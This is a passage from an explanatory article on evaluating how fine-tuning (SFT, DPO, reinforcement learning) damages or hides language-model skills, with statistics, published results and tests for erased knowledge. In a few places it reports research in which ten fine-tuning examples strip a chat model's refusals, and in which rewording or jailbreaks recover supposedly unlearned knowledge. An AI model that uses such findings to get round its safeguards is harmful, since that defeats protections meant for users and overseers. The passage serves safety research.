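| Obscure facts | −20 | 8.8 | 0.45 | −9.0 |

If true changes and errors are both normally distributed, the probability that the model got worse is about 98% for the language and 94% for obscure facts. These probabilities may be high enough to justify collecting more questions or trying a repair, even though the significance test on obscure facts was inconclusive.

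These figures depend heavily on μ and τ, and five skills are too few to estimate them well. Partial pooling can also hide the damage this evaluation is meant to find. If tuning ruins one rare skill and leaves the rest alone, pooling moves the estimated change in that skill towards zero. It is safer to pool similar skills, such as several low-resource languages, and report the measured changes beside the pooled ones.

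An evaluator can also combine small slices. Together, the language and obscure-facts slices have 27 lost answers and 7 gained (p = 0.0008). This would be strong evidence that rare skills declined as a group only if the evaluator had planned to combine the slices before seeing the results. Even then, it wouldn't show that both skills had declined.

Pooling also helps with the bias that comes from picking out the worst result. Suppose 20 skills each truly fall by 4 points, and each measured fall has a standard error of 5 points. On average, the worst of the 20 will appear to have fallen by about 13 points. If a team tries to repair that skill and retests it on new questions, it should expect to measure a loss of only 4 points even if the repair does nothing, so it could easily credit the repair with recovering 9 points.

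To avoid this, the evaluator can use half of each slice to find the worst skill and the other half to measure its loss. The estimate from the second half is unbiased, but its standard error is about 1.4 times that of the full slice. If questions are scarce, it is better to write new ones for the chosen skill.

### Noise from the training run

All the tests so far compare one base model with one tuned model. They can show that this tuned model lost a skill, but not that the tuning method would cause the same loss again. A number called the seed controls the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples, so two runs with different seeds produce different models.

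Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same Greek reasoning model three times, changing only the seed. The runs averaged 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They estimate the uncertainty from the choice of 1,000 questions at ±3.4 points and describe the variation from training as roughly twice as large. They had previously interpreted several differences between training recipes that were smaller than the gap between these runs.

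The low score came mostly from logic, where the three runs scored 56.2%, 35.6% and 54.0%. The second run also failed to give the requested final line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. In all three runs, however, the model reasoned in Greek, and its typical reasoning length varied only from 132 to 152 words. Training noise can therefore affect some measures much more than others, so an evaluator should estimate it separately for each skill.

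More questions don't reduce this noise. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 4.4 points and the choice of questions adds a standard error of 1.7, the score from a single run estimates the recipe's average with a standard error of √(4.4² + 1.7²), or 4.7 points. Ten times as many questions would reduce that standard error only to 4.4. Averaging four training runs, all tested on the original questions, would reduce it to 2.8.

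To compare two recipes, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate the number of runs needed for each as

2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ]²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. For a two-sided 5% test with a 90% chance of success, a σ of 4.4 and a Δ of 6.3 points give about 11 runs per version. Detecting 3.2 points would take about 40. They couldn't afford either.

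Three runs are too few for these numbers to be reliable. The researchers' 95% interval for σ is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from 3 to about 400. The formula also assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, but two runs near 76 and one near 69 could instead mean that training occasionally goes wrong. It would take more runs to tell which explanation is right.

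A significance test on the questions does not account for training noise. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared two runs of the same model design that differed only in their seed, and found a statistically significant difference in how well they predicted text. An evaluator who used the same test to compare two methods could mistake such a difference for an effect of the method.

Sampling a model's answers several times can't replace training it several times. Harmon and colleagues also used at least three seeds, but theirs controlled how a finished model sampled its answers. Their repetitions reduce prediction noise but don't show how another training run would have turned out.

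How much training noise matters depends on the decision. A company about to release a tuned model needs to know what that model can do, and it can find out by testing the model on a large enough set of questions. A researcher who claims that DPO damages translation needs several DPO runs, because the damage in a single run may be due to chance. Someone comparing two published models usually has one run of each, so they can show at most that this particular tuned model translates worse than its base.

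## Which skills have been found to fall and which to hold

Most published comparisons test only one training run per method, but some results recur. Turning a base model into an assistant usually raises its mathematics scores, even when the model can no longer answer some other questions it used to get right. Further SFT of a finished assistant can badly damage its performance in other languages. DPO does less harm than SFT on most tests, but not on tests of calibration or random choice.

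### From base model to assistant

Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 trained models with the models they started from. The table shows their results for two models after instruction tuning. Lost and gained answers are given as percentages of all questions and are corrected for lucky guesses. The correction subtracts the same amount from both, so gains minus losses are close to the uncorrected change in accuracy. The number in brackets is the ceiling, the largest possible loss.

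| Group | Qwen2.5-7B: lost | Gained | Net | Llama 3.1 8B: lost | Gained | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 5.4 (60.8) | 17.5 | +12.1 | 6.9 (64.5) | 11.2 | +4.3 |
| "Culture" | 16.5 (64.8) | 5.2 | −11.3 | 25.3 (79.1) | 3.9 | −21.4 |
| Logic | 8.4 (52.5) | 14.6 | +6.2 | 10.9 (42.5) | 17.0 | +6.1 |
| "Knowledge" | 15.0 (58.4) | 7.5 | −7.5 | 20.6 (60.8) | 10.8 | −9.8 |
| Language | 9.2 (45.1) | 8.3 | −0.9 | 10.4 (39.9) | 8.9 | −1.5 |
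| Liberal arts | 6.6 (74.2) | 5.7 | −0.9 | 7.6 (64.6) | 9.8 | +2.2 |
| Mathematics | 4.2 (47.3) | 19.0 | +14.8 | 7.3 (30.5) | 19.3 | +12.0 |
| Science and technology | 5.4 (56.5) | 11.9 | +6.5 | 5.9 (45.5) | 15.1 | +9.2 |
| All | 8.2 (58.6) | 11.0 | +2.8 | 10.8 (54.5) | 11.4 | +0.6 |

Llama's overall accuracy hardly changed, although more than a tenth of its answers went from right to wrong. Both models improved most in mathematics, where the chat models could reason in writing and the base models mostly could not.

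The smallest losses in the table may be largely noise. Even if Qwen had forgotten no mathematics, learned as much as its scores suggest, and guessed again wherever it still didn't know the answer, the corrected loss would be 2.9%, assuming four options per question. That is not far below the measured 4.2%. Guessing again cannot explain a net fall of 11 or 21 points in "Culture", but that group contains only two tasks, about sports and films.

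Larger models lost less. Between the 3-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the overall loss fell from 8.5% to 6.7%, or from 17% to 9% of the ceiling. Gains also shrank, from 10.5% to 8.2%. (One passage in the paper states that gains increase with size, which contradicts the paper's table.) A large model has fewer wrong answers to correct, so smaller gains don't mean that tuning works less well on it.

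"Knowledge" doesn't follow this pattern. Its losses were 6.8%, 15.0%, 23.4% and 15.3% from the smallest model to the largest. The 14-billion-parameter base model, which had the worst loss, started with a higher score in this group than the 32-billion one. It also lost 13.7% of answers in this group after further pretraining on code, while the 32-billion one lost 3.8%. Perhaps luck raised the 14-billion model's starting score, or the worked examples in the prompt suited it unusually well.

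None of these results isolates the effect of preference tuning. For example, Llama's instruction-tuned version went through SFT, DPO and rejection sampling, and Harmon and colleagues measured only their combined effect.

### What reasoning training changes

The same base model can become a reasoning model instead, one trained to write out long solutions before answering. QwQ-32B and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B both come from the Qwen2.5-32B base model, so they make a useful pair:

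| Group | Instruction-tuned: lost | Gained | QwQ: lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.5 | 15.9 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| Logic | 4.6 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 11.8 |
| "Knowledge" | 15.3 | 7.7 | 13.2 | 9.0 |
| "Culture" | 15.2 | 3.0 | 15.7 | 2.9 |
| All | 6.7 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 10.3 |

Reasoning training brought larger gains in mathematics and logic, but scores in the two weak groups fell by about as much as before. Since two quite different training methods produced similar drops on the same questions, the cause may lie in the test. For instance, only the base models received worked examples, which could easily help with a task such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

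Harmon and colleagues' other results offer a partial check. They also tested instruction-tuned models that developers had trained further on small sets of reasoning examples, so neither model in the pair needed worked examples. One of these, s1.1-32B, was trained from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B. It lost 2.3% of answers in "Knowledge" and gained 11.3%, a net gain of 9 points that roughly cancels the earlier net fall of 7.6. A small dataset is very unlikely to have retaught that many facts. However, "Knowledge" includes a counting task, which written reasoning would help with.

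In "Culture", s1.1-32B lost 7.5% and gained 4.6%, so there the score fell again, even without the difference in prompts.

Results from training on more data varied widely. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, barely changed, losing 1.3% of answers and gaining 1.4%. OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, lost 28.8% and gained 4.2%. Its accuracy fell by about ten points even in mathematics, which suggests that at least part of the drop came from the form of its answers. Harmon and colleagues list OpenMath2 among the models trained from an instruction-tuned model, but its ceilings in their table match those of the Llama base model in every shared group, so it probably belongs with the models trained from a base model.

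One of the clearest losses occurred in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba made by pretraining its general base model further on mathematical text, without assistant training. In the liberal arts, which include history, law and philosophy, the math model lost 20.0% of answers and gained only 1.6%. Both models were base models given the same kind of prompt, so a difference in prompting is less likely to explain the loss. The equivalent model trained on code lost 7.0% and gained 2.2%. Further training on a narrow range of text can evidently damage unrelated knowledge more than a developer's full instruction tuning does.

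### Training an existing assistant further

Thede and colleagues used CapTrack to study how a finished assistant changes when a company tunes it for its own field. They started with three Qwen 3 models, two Llama models and two Gemma 3 models, all already post-trained by their developers and ranging from 4 to 80 billion parameters. The SFT data had 60,000 examples, half of them legal or medical, and the DPO data had 126,000 preference pairs, 40% of them from the target field. The researchers tuned each model with SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO, making one pass through the data for each stage.

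SFT did much more damage than DPO. In a controlled comparison with the same amount of data, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size, scores fell by an average of 12.66% after SFT and 2.71% after DPO. In the main experiment, where DPO's learning rate was a fifth of SFT's, scores fell by an average of 2.43% after DPO. Gentler settings therefore don't fully explain why DPO did less damage.

The model families reacted very differently. These are some of the average changes after SFT on legal data, relative to each family's scores before it:

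| Ability | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, mathematics and code | −4.3% | −11.3% | stable |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Covering the main points in an answer | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

Qwen and Llama were the model families that lost ability in other languages, while Gemma was largely unaffected. Llama's multilingual score fell by 29.4% after SFT. DPO alone lowered multilingual scores by about 9%, its clearest damage to any ability. A company that works in several languages might reasonably prefer Gemma despite its other losses, even though Qwen looks like the safe choice in this table.

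The models became only slightly worse at using information in the prompt and staying faithful to a source, and their handling of long texts was stable apart from a small decline in Gemma. Tool use mostly held too, falling 7.2% for Llama after SFT and 5.3% for Qwen after DPO. But Llama became 16.6% worse at keeping track of a conversation over several turns, and Gemma 10.2% worse. Model size didn't consistently predict the losses, although smaller models lost more accuracy in citing sources.

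DPO after SFT reversed some of the losses. Llama's drop in instruction-following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage of the main points went from 14.1% below the original to 4.8% above it. Mathematics partly recovered, but results for code were less consistent.

These averages mix skills with habits. Of the 19 abilities the researchers plotted for Gemma, three were changes in length, formatting, and willingness to respond to a prompt whose question had been cut off. That willingness fell by 54.9%, though refusing such a prompt may be sensible. In a simple average of the 19, these three would contribute 7.4 points of decline. Without them, SFT would still look worse than DPO because it did more harm to reasoning, languages and instruction following, but the gap would be smaller than the one between 12.66% and 2.71%.

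CapTrack also can't show what preference tuning does to a base model, because it measures losses from the developer's assistant, which has already been preference-tuned. Suppose a base model scores 80% on a skill and its developer's assistant scores 65%. If DPO on legal data then lowers the score to 63.4%, CapTrack reports a loss of 2.5%, although the score is 21% below the base model's. If the developer's own preference tuning has already ruined a skill, a second round can't lower the score much further, so it may appear harmless.

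Starting from a finished assistant may also exaggerate the harm from SFT. The assistant has already learned to write long, well-formatted answers that people like, and SFT on a public dataset can undo this by teaching it to write like the dataset instead. Some of what DPO recovered afterwards may have been those habits.

### Preference tuning on its own

To measure the effect of preference tuning separately, an evaluator needs the model from just before that stage. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, started from an SFT version of Qwen3.5-4B, trained it eight times on the same preference pairs, and fixed the analysis in advance. The objective was length-normalized DPO plus an SFT term that keeps the preferred answers probable. The preference pairs and the three test tasks, with 160 questions each, came from work with company filings.

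| Task | What the model must write | In the preference data? | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A company's code, a section and a date, in JSON | No | −0.55 |
| Tool call | The name of a tool and its inputs, in JSON | Yes | −3.52 |
| Routing | One of five labels, and nothing else | No | −30 |

Only extraction passed the test for being intact, with a margin of 5 points. Routing was the worst of the three tasks in all eight runs, so an unlucky seed cannot explain its fall.

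Tool calls appeared in the preference data and still did worse than extraction, so including a task in that data did not protect it. Yuan suggests that style may matter more. In most of the pairs, the preferred answer was an analysis of about 200 words and the rejected one was a cut-down version, and a bare label is very different from a long analysis. Yuan tested only three tasks and doesn't claim to have shown this. Extraction may also have held up because at least half of its questions concerned a company and section that the preference data had covered.

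The routing loss involved wrong answers as well as format errors. Invalid labels increased sharply for part of the run and then became rarer, but valid labels that were wrong kept increasing. An evaluator who tested only the finished model would have missed the rise in invalid labels, and one who stopped midway might have attributed the whole loss to format.

In extraction, by contrast, the apparent loss was due to answer format. Midway through training, measured accuracy was 61.6% because the scoring program rejected "1" when the key had "Item 1". Once the program treated these as the same, accuracy was 98.8%.

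These results come from one small model, artificial preferences and an update to 0.034% of the model's parameters. Yuan also did no run without the SFT term, so could not tell how much that term protected the model. The results still show that preference tuning alone can ruin one skill and leave a similar one intact.

DPO can also help. *StatLLaMA* (2026) specialized a small Llama model in statistics. The SFT version did better on a statistics exam but was weaker in general. DPO then improved its scores on school mathematics and science questions, and slightly improved its statistics score again. This agrees with the partial recovery in CapTrack, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single project that chose its best configuration from several.

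The 2022 GPT-3 results are still the most direct evidence on preference tuning of a model that was not already an assistant. RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores more than SFT did on translation and on DROP with worked examples in the prompt, which is the opposite of CapTrack's result.

### Calibration

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration even when accuracy rises. It cites OpenAI's results for GPT-4 as evidence, so it does not add a second measurement. It also mentions that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own earlier output than when it is presented as a user's. An evaluator comparing confidence before and after tuning should therefore attribute the answer to the same source both times.

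*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) comes closer to separating the effects of the training methods. It trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same questions with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, using tests of reading, common sense, news classification, mathematics and trivia. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

The loss functions help to explain this. Suppose that for some kind of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and nothing in the question shows which applies. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%, which is perfect calibration. The DPO loss for pairs of a right and a wrong answer is lowest when

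σ(β × h) = 0.7, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

and h is the increase in the log odds of A over B since training began. With β = 0.05, the value in that experiment, h is log(0.7/0.3)/0.05, or about 17. The odds of A would have to become 23 million times higher. Training stops long before that, but it pushes the model towards near certainty in an answer that is wrong three times in ten.

The experiment is a less natural test for mathematics and trivia, where the rejected answer was an empty string, so DPO never compared a right answer with a plausible wrong one. The starting model had also already been instruction-tuned, so the comparison doesn't show how much calibration SFT would preserve in a base model.

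### Languages, dialects and examples in the prompt

Skill in languages other than English is one of the better-documented losses from fine-tuning. CapTrack reports such losses, and GPT-3's translation scores also fell after tuning. The evidence is still coarse, because CapTrack's published profiles combine reading and mathematics in a dozen or so languages into one number, and translating into English is a different skill from answering a question in Telugu.

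Dialects are even harder to judge because neither Thede and colleagues nor Harmon and colleagues scored any separately. A good result in a standard language doesn't show that a model has kept the dialects. For example, a model might keep standard German and lose Swiss German, and CapTrack would not detect the loss.

Learning from examples in the prompt also needs its own test. Scores fell only slightly in the category CapTrack calls in-context learning, but its questions come from HotpotQA and BoolQ, which test reading comprehension. A model could be very good at finding answers in a passage and still fail to work out a new rule from five examples.

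The DROP scores from 2022 give some indirect evidence that the tuned models could still learn from examples. Four worked examples raised the base model's score by 7.8 points, the SFT model's by 20.1 and the RLHF model's by 14.7. But the tuned models may mostly have learned to keep their answers short, which the base model did not need to learn.

A better test uses a rule that no model can know beforehand. The prompt could label names of flowers "dax" and names of tools "wug", then ask for the label of "tulip". The evaluator would test the base and tuned models on the same items with 0, 2, 8 and 32 examples and compare how fast accuracy rises. If the tuned model needs 32 examples to match the base model's accuracy with 8, it has become worse at learning from the prompt, even if it scores higher on every ordinary benchmark.

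### Reasoning after safety training

Some developers train a model to reason, then train it to refuse dangerous requests. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that the reasoning training made the model better at reasoning but less safe, and that the safety training then restored its safety but reduced its reasoning ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, of the two safety datasets used in these experiments, the one that made the model safer also did more harm to its general abilities.

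The survey defines the safety tax as a sacrifice that safety training makes "inevitably", which settles by definition what experiments are supposed to find out. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way to avoid the tax, has a more useful definition. If J_r is a model's reasoning performance, the tax is

J_r(before safety training) − J_r(after safety training)

when that is positive, and zero otherwise. This allows for a safety method that costs nothing. But J_r is a single number, so it can hide the loss of a particular kind of reasoning.

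The definition also counts the whole loss as an effect of safety training, though further fine-tuning of any kind might have caused some of it. To isolate the effect of the safety content, an evaluator could train a second copy of the model on the same number of harmless questions, with answers of the same length and style. If both copies lose five points in mathematics, the safety content did not cause the loss.

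The style of the training examples may matter. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that earlier work found a better balance between safety and reasoning when the safety examples had shorter reasoning.

Safety is one of the skills that can fall. In CapTrack, DPO for legal work made Llama 7.1% worse at refusing unsafe requests but left most other abilities nearly unchanged.

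### When reinforcement learning improves recall

Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning models recalled facts as well as or better than instruction-tuned models from the same developers, which is evidence against the idea that tuning simply trades memory for reasoning. They compared eight pairs of models and asked for answers without explanation. On MedConceptsQA, which asks what medical codes mean, the reasoning model scored 6 to 27 points higher in every pair. For example, DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1% and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, scored 77.8%. On PopQA, where knowledge has less of a formal structure, the advantage ranged from nothing to 13 points.

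These finished products differ in several ways, so comparing them isn't enough to attribute the difference to reinforcement learning. The controlled experiment described earlier provides better evidence. Reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's recall to 10.1%, while SFT raised it to only 0.96%. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 7.05% and 0.64%.

To find which part of the method mattered, the researchers then had the smaller model write its own answers, kept the correct ones, and trained it on them with the ordinary SFT loss. Doing this once gave 2.40%. Repeating it throughout training, so that the answers always came from the current model, gave 9.62%, about as good as full reinforcement learning. Most of the advantage over SFT therefore came from the source of the training answers, and the learning algorithm added little.

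These findings are compatible with the evidence that instruction tuning weakens recall. Khalil and Mourad compared instruction-tuned models with base models, while Zhang and colleagues compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones. Recall could fall during instruction tuning and recover during reasoning training. The recovery may depend on how the model learned to reason, since models trained to imitate another model's reasoning sometimes did worse than both their base and instruction-tuned counterparts.

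### Results by skill and training stage

The table lists the main findings. "Full tuning" means everything a developer did to turn a base model into an assistant. Percentages are relative to the score before tuning.

| Skill | Full tuning of a base model | SFT alone | Preference tuning alone | Reinforcement learning or reasoning training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Up 12 to 15 points | Down in Llama and Gemma assistants | Little change in assistants | Up 21 points in QwQ-32B | Harmon and colleagues; Thede and colleagues |
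| Factual recall | Down 8 to 35 points on numerical facts | Up by under 1 point on facts the model had missed | Largely kept in assistants | Up by 7 to 10 points on facts the model had missed | Khalil and Mourad; Thede and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
| Other languages | Not tested | Down by up to 29.4% in assistants; GPT-3's translation down 4.8 BLEU points | Down about 9% in assistants; GPT-3's translation down a further 8.5 | Not tested | Thede and colleagues; Ouyang and colleagues |
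| Long texts | Not tested | Mostly held | Mostly held | Not tested | Thede and colleagues |
| Calibration | Worse in GPT-4 | Good | Worse | Worse | OpenAI; *Know When You're Wrong* |
| Random choice | Worse | Worse in most tests | Usually worse again | Little further change in the larger model | West and Potts |

"Not tested" applies only to the studies in that row. The effect of the starting model is clearest in mathematics, where tuning a base model raised the score but further SFT on an assistant model often lowered it.

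### Does SFT or preference tuning do more harm?

In CapTrack, SFT was by far the more harmful method, but in West and Potts' tests of randomness, the SFT models mostly stayed closer to the base model than the DPO models did. Part of this conflict arises because the DPO model had been through SFT first, so its distance from the base includes the damage from both stages. When the two stages are measured separately, SFT did more of the harm in hide-and-seek and DPO did more in rock-paper-scissors.

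DPO harmed some skills more than SFT did, and the best-supported explanation is that the effect depends on the type of skill. *Know When You're Wrong* started from an already tuned model, as CapTrack did, and used the same data for SFT and DPO. Calibration was worse after DPO than after SFT, and the starting model and the choice of questions can't explain that difference.

CapTrack could not have found this kind of damage because it ran every model at a temperature of 0, where only the most probable answer counts. DPO tends to concentrate probability on one answer. Suppose it raises the probability of "7" from 20% to 80%. If 7 is the correct answer to a sum and was already the most probable answer, the model's score stays the same. But the same change makes the model nearly useless at picking a random number.

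The starting model probably matters as well. GPT-3 had never been preference-tuned, and its translation and reading skills fell more under RLHF than under SFT. CapTrack's assistants had already been through post-training, so a further round of DPO may have mostly reinforced what they already did. But the two studies also used different methods and models, and benchmarks from different decades, so the contrast is only suggestive.

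DPO can also make a model's choices more random, if the training data reward randomness. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to pick random numbers from a given range, using about 3,000 pairs of groups of numbers made for the purpose. The original model strongly favoured 7. After tuning, its choices were much closer to even. DPO did better than SFT, and a version of DPO that compares whole groups of answers did better still. Ordinary preference data don't reward randomness, because each pair marks one answer as better.

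The subject of the data seems to matter less. When Thede and colleagues replaced their legal data with general data from the Tulu 3 project, some abilities declined less and others more. Specializing in law therefore does not fully explain the harm from SFT in CapTrack.

"DPO" also refers to several variants of the method. Yuan's study and the random-number study both added a supervised term to keep the preferred answers probable. Thede and colleagues give the formula for plain DPO, but the settings they list include a weight for such a term. The added term may partly explain why the assistants in these studies kept so much.

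One experiment could separate most of these explanations. An evaluator would take a base model and its finished assistant, train each with SFT and with DPO on the same prompts and preferred answers, and repeat every run with several seeds. The evaluator would then test all the resulting models on translation and mathematics at temperature 0, and on calibration and random choice from their full probabilities. If DPO harmed calibration and random choice more than translation and mathematics from both starting points, the skill would be the main explanation. If DPO was harmless only when it started from the assistant, CapTrack's reassuring result would not apply to base models.

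## Telling a lost skill from one the model no longer shows

Suppose that fine-tuning lowers a model's score on French questions from 60% to 35%, and that the loss remains after a fair test with several prompts. The tuned model clearly does worse, but its French could be in any of three states:

- Available: some prompt that the evaluator has not tried would bring it back.
- Stored but unreachable: the parameters still contain what the skill needs, but no prompt brings it out.
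- Erased: the model would have to learn French again, as if it had never known any.

For facts, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define erasure exactly. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the parameters after the original training, and U the later training. The fact is gone if

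I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true year had been 1949, the final parameters would not have been predictably different. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, and even a faint trace of the date would count as information. A more practical criterion is that the tuned model relearns the skill no faster than a model that never had it.

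### What each test can show

| Test | If the skill appears | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| New wording or another language | It is available | Another wording might still work |
| Worked examples in the prompt | It is available, unless the examples taught it | It may still be stored |
| Many samples | It is available but rare, if the model does better than guessing | Correct answers are very rare, but the skill may still be stored |
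| Brief retraining, compared with a model that never had the skill | The parameters had kept something specific to it | This is evidence of erasure, but not proof |
| A probe of the model's internal activations | Information about the answer is present | This probe did not find any |

Only the first three tests can show that a user could still get the model to use the skill, and no test can prove that the skill is erased.

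### Prompts and repeated samples

The main reason to keep trying new prompts is the hypothesis that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from a prompt. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed it in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2023). *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost abilities.

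If they are right, tuning should reduce performance less on prompts unlike the tuning data. In the earlier translation example, tuning lowered the model's probability of translating from 80% to 17%. Suppose the tuning data was almost all in English, and tuning only halves the odds of translation for a German version of the prompt, from 4 to 2. The probability then falls from 80% to 67%.

Some of the largest effects of rewording come from research on unlearning, which is deliberately training a model to lose certain knowledge, usually because it is dangerous. Doshi and Stickland (2024) found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that simple rewording or five worked examples could raise accuracy on the supposedly removed knowledge more than tenfold.

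A failure in another language is hard to interpret because the model may never have had the skill in that language. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, suggest that pretraining data limit which tasks a model can solve, both before and after instruction tuning. The evaluator should therefore check that the base model passes the translated test before testing the tuned model.

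Worked examples have the opposite problem, since they may teach the skill instead of uncovering it. A model could learn a simple labelling task from five examples. But it can't work out one author's birthday from five other authors' birthdays, so if such examples lead it to give the right birthday again, it must have kept that knowledge.

Sampling many answers, as in a pass@k comparison, can reveal a skill that the model now shows only rarely. If none of 1,000 independent samples is correct, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the chance of a correct answer is below about 0.3%, which for a user who asks once is practically the same as the skill being erased.

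### Brief retraining

If no prompt works, the evaluator can retrain the model on part of the lost material and test it on the rest. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, using facts about invented people, which a model could not have learned elsewhere. They trained a model on details of 100,000 of these people, such as their birthdays and universities, and tuned it to answer questions about them. They then tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

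The researchers took copies of the model from throughout this training, retrained each on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. One invented person's birthday is no help in working out another's, so the retraining could not have taught the model the answers. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the final model scored 96%. Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting" and summarize their explanation as

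Task Performance = Task Alignment + Underlying Knowledge

where task alignment is the ability to apply knowledge to a particular task. The plus sign is misleading, since a model with all the knowledge and no alignment would score about zero.

Their safety experiment is weaker evidence. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every harmful request in a test, then refused none after tuning on ten examples that gave it an obedient new identity. Training on ten refusals brought its refusal rate back to about 99%. But refusing is easy to learn, so a model with no earlier safety training might also have learned to refuse from ten examples. The researchers report no such comparison.

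Deeb and Roger applied the same idea to real facts. They used several unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B to remove knowledge such as the dates of twentieth-century events, while limiting the damage to other abilities. They then retrained the model on 628 questions about the removed facts and tested it on 157 others. For knowledge from pretraining, the model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining.

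This recovery rate gives credit for guessing. Suppose the original model scores 70% on four-option questions. A model that had lost everything would still score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 36%. If the unlearned model recovers to 61.6%, its recovery rate is 88%, but subtracting the 25% from both scores lowers it to (61.6 − 25)/(70 − 25), or 81%.

Deliberate removal leaves much behind, but this doesn't show that accidental losses are also mostly hidden. Unlearning methods aim to change as little else as possible, while ordinary fine-tuning has no such limit and can run for much longer.

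If a model can partly learn a skill from the retraining questions, the evaluator also needs a control model that never had the skill. Suppose that, after identical retraining, the base model scores 70% on new questions, the tuned model 65% and the control 45%. Retraining alone accounts for 45%, so the tuned model kept about (65 − 45)/(70 − 45), or 80%, of the base model's advantage. If no such control exists, the evaluator can sometimes use invented material instead, such as a made-up language with a similar grammar.

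Many studies count the training steps needed to bring a skill back. Deeb and Roger object that these counts usually lack a reliable baseline. If a skill returns after 50 steps, we can't tell whether that is fast without knowing how many steps a model would need to learn it for the first time.

### How facts can disappear and come back

Palit and colleagues found a case where forgotten facts returned without retraining on them. They also used invented biographies, but divided the possible answers, such as cities, into two sets. The model first learned about people with answers from both sets, then about new people with answers from the second set only. Recall of the old facts whose answers were in the first set collapsed, partly returned as training on the new people continued, then slowly declined again.

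The collapse happens because learning the new facts shifts the model's activations for all the old facts in the same direction, towards answers in the second set. Suppose that for an old question, the model gives the right answer, Boston, a score of 5. The other cities in the first set score at most 3, and the highest score in the second set is 1. If training adds 6 to every city in the second set, the highest score there becomes 7, and the model answers with that city instead of Boston. Boston still has the highest score in the first set, and subtracting 6 from the second set would make it the answer again.

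When the researchers subtracted this common shift from the trained model's scores, the collapse disappeared but the slow decline remained. The network rescales its activations to a fixed size, so a large common shift leaves less room for the differences between facts. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift becomes a hindrance, and training partly reverses it.

The researchers then tested OLMo 2 1B, an open model pretrained on real text. Fine-tuning on new facts again made it fail on facts it had known. Removing the largest single component of the change in each weight matrix largely undid this failure, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

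When the new facts were about invented people, the model also recovered the old facts as training continued. When they were about real products and their manufacturers, it never did, though the edit still restored most of the old facts. Palit and colleagues suggest that the shift persisted with products because a product's type hints at its manufacturer, so the shift remained useful. However, the two sets of facts also differed in other ways, and they tested only one pretrained model. Still, an evaluator who tests a single checkpoint could record a loss as permanent when further training would reverse it.

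### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used one to compare what three instruction-tuned models stored with what they expressed. For each question, they paired each right answer with each wrong one and calculated the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. Two right and five wrong answers make ten pairs, so a model that orders eight correctly scores 0.8.

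"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" measures how often a model scores a right answer above a wrong one. It compares scores based on the model's own output probabilities with scores from a probe of its hidden states, trained on other questions. Over about 1,700 questions, the probe's result was on average a relative 40% higher, with a gap of 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 samples.

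This is good evidence that a model can store knowledge that sampling can't reach, at least with the one wording that the researchers used for each question. It doesn't show that tuning made the knowledge unreachable, because they did not test the base models. The knowledge also wasn't in a usable form, because the probe could only recognize correct answers, not produce them. The researchers had to add the missing answers to the list themselves, which a user who doesn't know the answers couldn't do.

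A probe can also miss knowledge that the model still has. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on models treated with the unlearning method RMU, even though jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) can still extract the knowledge. A probe reads only the activations that a particular prompt produces, and these may not reflect everything stored in the parameters.

### From suppression to erasure

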